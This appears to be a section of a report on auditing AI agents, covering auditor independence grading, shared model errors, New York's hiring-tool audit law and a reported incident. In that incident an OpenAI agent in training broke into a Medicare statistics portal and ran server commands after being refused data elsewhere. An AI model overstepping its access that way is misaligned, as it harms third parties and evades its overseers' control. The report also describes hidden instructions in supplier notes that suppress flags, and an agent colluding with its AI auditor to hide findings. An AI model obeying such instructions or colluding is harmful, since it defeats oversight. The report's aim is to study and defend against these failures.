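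Choosing an AI auditor from another model family may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and the models' accuracy mattered more than their family. A bank choosing an AI auditor should therefore measure how many known errors each candidate catches on the bank's own cases, rather than rely on the vendor's name.

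Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor could ask two models separately whether "the bank posted this credit by the deadline" and whether "the bank posted this credit after the deadline". Only one statement can be true of a posted credit, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, because an auditor who doesn't know the right answer can't detect when both models accept only the false statement.

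Models may also favour their own work. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI judges preferred their own text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study that measured this bias in GPT-4. An AI auditor makes a similar judgement when it decides whether an agent's investigation of a claim was reasonable. If the auditor and the agent run on the same model, the auditor may judge the investigation too leniently.

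### Grading the auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor and on how much substrate the auditor shares with the system it examines.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting |
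| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, guardrails or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools; at most the same cloud |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data |

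They give internal audit grade 1 for control, which seems harsh. Internal auditors who report to the board, as the IIA wants, would get the same grade as a compliance team that reports to the executive in charge of the agent.

On the substrate scale, a person who repeats a check by hand counts as grade 3 for that check, as does a simple program that uses no AI, provided the program gets its data by a separate route. A program that recalculates the bank's deadlines using data from the agent's own transaction query will inherit any fault in that query. Under the principle that "unknown is not independent", the substrate grade can't exceed 1 when a vendor won't disclose what its product runs on.

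A third scale grades how well the evidence resists tampering. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, if a regulator's auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own report, the audit gets grades of 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0.

The grades come out of a seven-step protocol that an outsider can check:

1. **Inventory.** The auditor lists the parts of the agent and of any AI auditor.
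2. **Control.** The auditor records who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. Contracts and payment records support this step, which might reveal that the company selling the bank an audit tool also hosts its agent.
3. **Substrate.** The auditor records the models, tools, guardrails and hosting in use on both sides, as they actually run.
4. **Evidence.** The auditor grades every record the conclusion depends on and states what it covers.
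5. **Probing.** The auditor attacks the agent and runs test scenarios, using a system at least one substrate grade away from the agent's. An outsider can repeat some of the tests.
6. **Decision.** A named person compares the three grades with the minimum for that level of risk, then signs the opinion or withholds it.
7. **Report.** The report gives the opinion and all three grades. If anyone has measured how well the auditor detects faults, it also gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together.

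The same steps apply when an AI agent audits work done by people. A model that checks invoices drafted by its own model family gets a substrate grade of 0, even if no agent took part in the payment.

### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a hypothetical agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that disagree. They consider four faults: a supplier's note contains hidden instructions that suppress a flag, a duplicate invoice arrives with altered payee details, an operator rewrites the log of flagged cases afterwards, and the agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to hide a finding.

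Suppose an internal audit team has a second agent repeat the matching. It uses the same model family and connections as the first, and works from logs that the provider controls. Its grades are 1 for control, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence. The model of this audit assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a cause both agents share, and that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds. For 1,000 faults of a kind that the logs can reveal:

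- The first agent misses 100.
- Ninety of these have a shared cause, so the second agent misses them too.
- The second agent catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average.
- The team reports 60% of those, which is 5.9 of the original 100.

The audit therefore finds 5.9% of missed faults involving hidden instructions or duplicate invoices. It finds none involving a rewritten log or secret coordination, because of the model's assumption that an auditor can find those only in tamper-evident records. Changing the 90% or the 60% would not affect these zeros.

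Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs and calculated the results from them, so none of these figures is a measurement. When they varied the shared portion from 80% to 95% and the reporting probability from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so the 5.9% is the contribution of the second agent, not of internal audit as a whole.

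The table shows how the results change with other audits. The three grades are for control, substrate and evidence, in that order.

| Audit in the model | Grades | Hidden instructions | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
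| Internal team, separate technology | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate technology | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, a bank gains little against hidden instructions by paying an outside firm to run the same AI model as the agent. It would do better to give its internal team different technology and stronger records. This is a useful warning against equating independence with being external, but the size of the gain is doubtful. For substrate grade 3, the model sets the assumed share of misses with a shared cause at only 5%, a figure borrowed from the upper end of an engineering standard for diverse safety equipment. If the separate AI models merit no more than grade 2, the outside firm's 77.3% falls to 45.8%.

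Even the estimated benefit at grade 2 may be too high. In the model, a second reviewer from a different vendor catches 50.9% of the agent's misses, compared with 9.9% for one from the same family. This gap is partly due to the assumption that every reviewer has the same 10% miss rate, but Gorbett and colleagues found that a reviewer's miss rate often matters more than its family.

The model also implies that adding more auditors of the same kind is nearly useless, since they all miss the faults with a shared cause. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, objected that a correlation between pairs of reviewers can't establish this. The correlation may arise because some faults are invisible to every reviewer, or because some are hard to spot but a ninth reviewer might still catch them. With a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.44, nine reviewers could all miss 4.6% of faults under the first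 explanation but only 0.9% under one version of the second. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the objection and now treat their figure as an upper limit. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to plant faults and test panels of three or more reviewers.

### Objections to the weakest-link rule

The case for using the lowest grade is that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved clean report. A captured auditor can approve a noncompliant system, an auditor with the agent's blind spots can miss what the agent missed, and altered records can hide violations.

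But the rule measures how well an audit resists manipulation, which is only part of how likely it is to find a mistake. Many faults involve no attacker. The September audit of the transfer-dispute agent would get a 1 for control, because internal auditors did it, and a 1 for evidence, because the bank controlled the call-centre log and the ledger. Its overall grade would be 1, but it still found the late credits because nobody had tried to hide them.

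The rule also treats a 2 on one scale as equal to a 2 on another, although nobody has calibrated the scales against each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum of 2 on all three for high-risk systems. In their model, an audit that just meets this minimum finds 45.8% of missed faults in its worst category. The internal team with separate technology finds at least 51.6% in every category but fails the minimum because of its control grade. A bank that followed the suggestion would reject the better audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and call the minimums placeholders.

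Averaging the three grades would be worse than using the lowest one. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 92.2% of cases, while the lowest grade did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in only 15.6% of cases but understated it in 34.4%, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade. This is good evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show that the lowest grade is the right choice. Each rule was also measured against the model's own results, so the comparison can't show which would work best on real audits.

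The model is also incomplete because it counts only missed faults, not false alarms. An AI auditor that flagged every payment would get a perfect result while overwhelming staff with false alarms. The protocol therefore includes the false-alarm rate, and a bank should ask a seller of AI audit tools for both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

Given these problems, the three separate grades are more useful than the single one. If any grade is zero, readers should ask which faults the audit couldn't have found. But an overall grade of 2 rather than 1 is only weak evidence that an audit is better.

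### A person has to sign

Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that a named person, never an AI system, must issue the audit opinion, and they cite British and American audit regulators in support. In the US, the PCAOB stresses continued human supervision of what generative AI produces. UK company law requires a named senior auditor to sign the audit report on a company's accounts. That person can be sued or lose the right to practise, but these threats can't deter a language model.

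A signature is weak protection if the signer can't check the work. A partner who receives 5,000 AI verdicts is in much the same position as the dispute staff who approved 17 of 20 planted errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that when the FRC reviewed the six largest UK audit firms, it found no formal monitoring of how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm can start this monitoring by planting known errors in the AI auditor's cases and counting how many reach the partner uncorrected.

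The division of work should also depend on what the signing partner can verify. For the transfer-dispute agent, a short program can recalculate every deadline, and a person can check the program's rule and data. A model from another vendor can read the rejection letters and flag suspicious ones, while people investigate a random sample that includes letters the model passed. If they find wrongful rejections that the model missed, the partner can still sign a conclusion on the deadlines, but should not use the model's passes to support a conclusion on the rejected claims.

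## Do audits of AI systems find the failures that matter?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's detection rates come from a model, and measurements from real audits of agents are scarce. In October 2026, METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a developer's monitoring of its agents and found gaps. Such a review can show that outsiders find weaknesses, but not how many they miss.

The closest evidence comes from New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools. These tools score or select job applicants but don't take a series of actions as an agent does, so the city's record is better evidence of how firms, auditors and enforcers behave than of how hard agents are to test.

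### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and must post a summary on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects and divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

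For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sample came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ in other parts of the job market.

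The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have posted a report where the students didn't find it. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool, since it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One of two employers using the same product could avoid the audit by giving interviews slightly more weight than the product's output. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this result "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have.

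Some employers have an audit done but keep it private. Several auditors studied in *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help an applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers may consider the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day the smaller risk. The auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below that level. Selective publication would explain the difference, although the study can't prove it.

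A bank could similarly narrow an audit by leaving an agent off its inventory or describing it as a drafting assistant. Its examiners would be more likely than the students to notice, because they can ask for the agent's permissions and records.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. The team included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights advocacy group. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The audits did reveal some disparities, including ones that employers had reason to hide.

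However, 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants, which weakens many of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

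The law also lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data. Some audits used applicant scores from a random-number generator, so the results had no connection to how the tool treats people. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

The city's rules did little to prevent this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor of a bank's agent has similar freedom, but others can more easily expose an error by recalculating the deadlines.

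### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

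The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. These violations are unconfirmed, and one company may account for several, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

The comparison also can't show how employers that posted no audits behaved. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which had already identified them as having posted audits. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a firm that sells such audits.

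The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the hotline lost most of the test complaints, so it was unlikely to provide such evidence.

Auditors of AI agents can use the Comptroller's method. If a bank relies on customers to report late credits, its auditor can phone in test disputes and see where they end up. The auditor can also recheck a sample of cases that the bank's reviewers have passed, because the city's reviewers had the same documents as the Comptroller's staff and still missed most of the potential problems.

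### How many organisations audit their agents

Surveys from 2026 report on AI policies and confidence, which are poor substitutes for a count of audits. ISACA polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields and found that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, while 25% had none. Of the respondents, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, but only 32% thought it could halt the system within an hour. ISACA sells training and certificates to the people it polled. The answers are also opinions, and nobody tested whether the 32% could stop a system in that time.

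In February, the IIA reported on a survey of more than 370 senior internal audit leaders in North America. Its research foundation published the survey with AuditBoard, which sells audit software. Four in ten respondents thought their departments were prepared for fraud that uses AI, which is a different problem from an agent that breaks the law by following its instructions.

CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* reports a survey in which 74% of organisations said they could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27% described their AI governance as fully mature. The headline also claims that only 27% "actually are" ready, but this doesn't follow, because both figures are self-assessments and a firm with immature governance could still pass a narrow audit.

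A state audit in New York gives firmer evidence, at least for government. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that none of the agencies examined had regularly audited its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. BABL AI also sells audits, but the state auditors made this finding. None of these figures shows how many organisations audit AI agents or what those audits find.

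### The agent that broke into a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare website, where it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

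The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says the incident happened during "internal training and evaluation". The company had documented the break-in by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, using an address for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours after that. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

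The table applies the stages of an audit to OpenAI's side of these events. It assumes an auditor with full access.

| Audit work | What it could have caught | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and boundary | Internal agents that could reach outside websites without the usual safeguards | This agent, if the audit covered only products for customers |
| Test of design | An agent that tries to break in when a simulated website refuses it data | A break-in by a method the simulated site didn't allow |
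| Random sample of past runs | Frequent misbehaviour | Almost certainly this run |
| Automated check of every run | The break-in, after it had happened | An attack that resembled ordinary web traffic |
| Review of incident procedures | The lack of a firm deadline for telling victims | The break-in itself |

A random sample would have been nearly useless because serious misbehaviour can be rare. If 1,000 of a billion runs contained a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Only the first two kinds of work could have prevented the breach, and only if the auditor had done them before June and OpenAI had acted on the results.

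An auditor at Services Australia could have had a security specialist attack the portal, which might have exposed the flaw before the agent did. The auditor could also have sent a test message to the security inbox and timed the reply. A review of written policies would probably have found neither problem. The Australian National Audit Office's audit, *Management of cyber security incidents*, had concluded that the agency was not well placed to keep working or recover after a significant incident, and Services Australia agreed to its ten recommendations. That audit covered preparation and recovery, so it doesn't show that auditors overlooked the flaw in the portal.

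In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined what happened after the breach and judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's incident procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. An auditor who tested those procedures against their stated purpose could have passed them.

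An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Nobody can say whether Services Australia would eventually have noticed. OpenAI may have discovered the June break-in late because its monitoring missed it or because nobody followed up an alert, and these failures need different remedies. The number of similar incidents is also unknown. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

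Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. A reporting deadline would address the 29-day delay, but the checks would help prevent another such breach only if they covered agents in internal training and evaluation.

### Criticisms of audits, and how well they hold up

Critics say that audits produce documents instead of better systems, and an audit based on random numbers is a fair example. According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. The best defence of audits is that other people can check the published ones. The Comptroller's staff and Gerchick's team could find faults in the New York audits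 because employers had to post them. Auditors can also rely less on documents by recalculating results from original records and planting errors, as in the September audit of the transfer-dispute agent.

Publication doesn't help if the audit measures the wrong thing. New York's audits cover sex and race but not age or disability. For tools that score applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. A tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still fill the top 5% almost entirely with men. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the audit will show no disparity even though almost all the interviewees are men. This is a serious objection to the law's criteria but a weaker one to auditing itself, because legislators can change what auditors must measure. Until they do, auditors can report where the required measure doesn't match how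 the employer uses the tool.

A clean report may also give false comfort. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no failing result among that auditor's published audits. A bad audit can be worse than none, because buyers may trust an auditor's pass more than the vendor's word, which is all the public would have without audits. A precise conclusion that names the period, the criteria and the exclusions reduces the danger for people who read it, but not for those who see only the word "passed" in an advertisement.

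Audits cost small firms more per case, because much of the work is the same whether an agent handles many cases or few. A hypothetical $100,000 audit costs $10 per dispute at a bank with 10,000 disputes a year and $500 per dispute at a bank with 200. New York tried to ease this burden by letting employers pool their data, which is partly why readers can't tell what an audit shows about a particular employer. A better solution is for small banks to share only the cost of testing a vendor's model. Each would still pay for an audit of its own set-up, so large banks would keep some of their advantage.

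### A study that could measure the effect

A count of audit findings can't show whether audits reduce failures, because a better auditor finds more failures. Researchers would need to measure failures separately from the audits. They could recruit banks that use AI agents to handle disputes, then have a randomly chosen half audited this year and the rest next year. A separate team, not told which banks had already been audited, would recalculate deadlines and reinvestigate rejected claims at all of them. If the audited banks had fewer late credits and wrongful rejections, the audits would be the likely cause.

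Such a study would have to be large. If 4% of disputes go wrong without an audit and 3% with one, researchers would need about 5,300 independent disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But the same agent handles all the disputes at a bank, so failures there are correlated. With 100 disputes per bank and a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, to about 31,500 disputes from 315 banks in each group. Checking more disputes per bank would help only a little, because researchers would still need about 265 banks per group however many disputes they checked at each. Measuring each bank's failure rate before the audits could reduce these numbers.

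Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution that found false data from both firms and their outside auditors. In one of these studies, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A similar experiment with banks could compare ways of appointing auditors.

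A smaller study could measure whether auditors find failures, though not whether banks then have fewer of them. Researchers would build copies of a bank's system, plant faults in some, such as a wrong deadline or an unused account with payment rights, and leave the others clean. Several audit teams would examine each copy without knowing whether it contained planted faults. The results would give a detection rate for each type of fault and a false-alarm rate from the clean copies. Planting faults is the more practical way to test whether an audit could catch a break-in like the one in June, because such break-ins are so rare that the large study would almost certainly record none.
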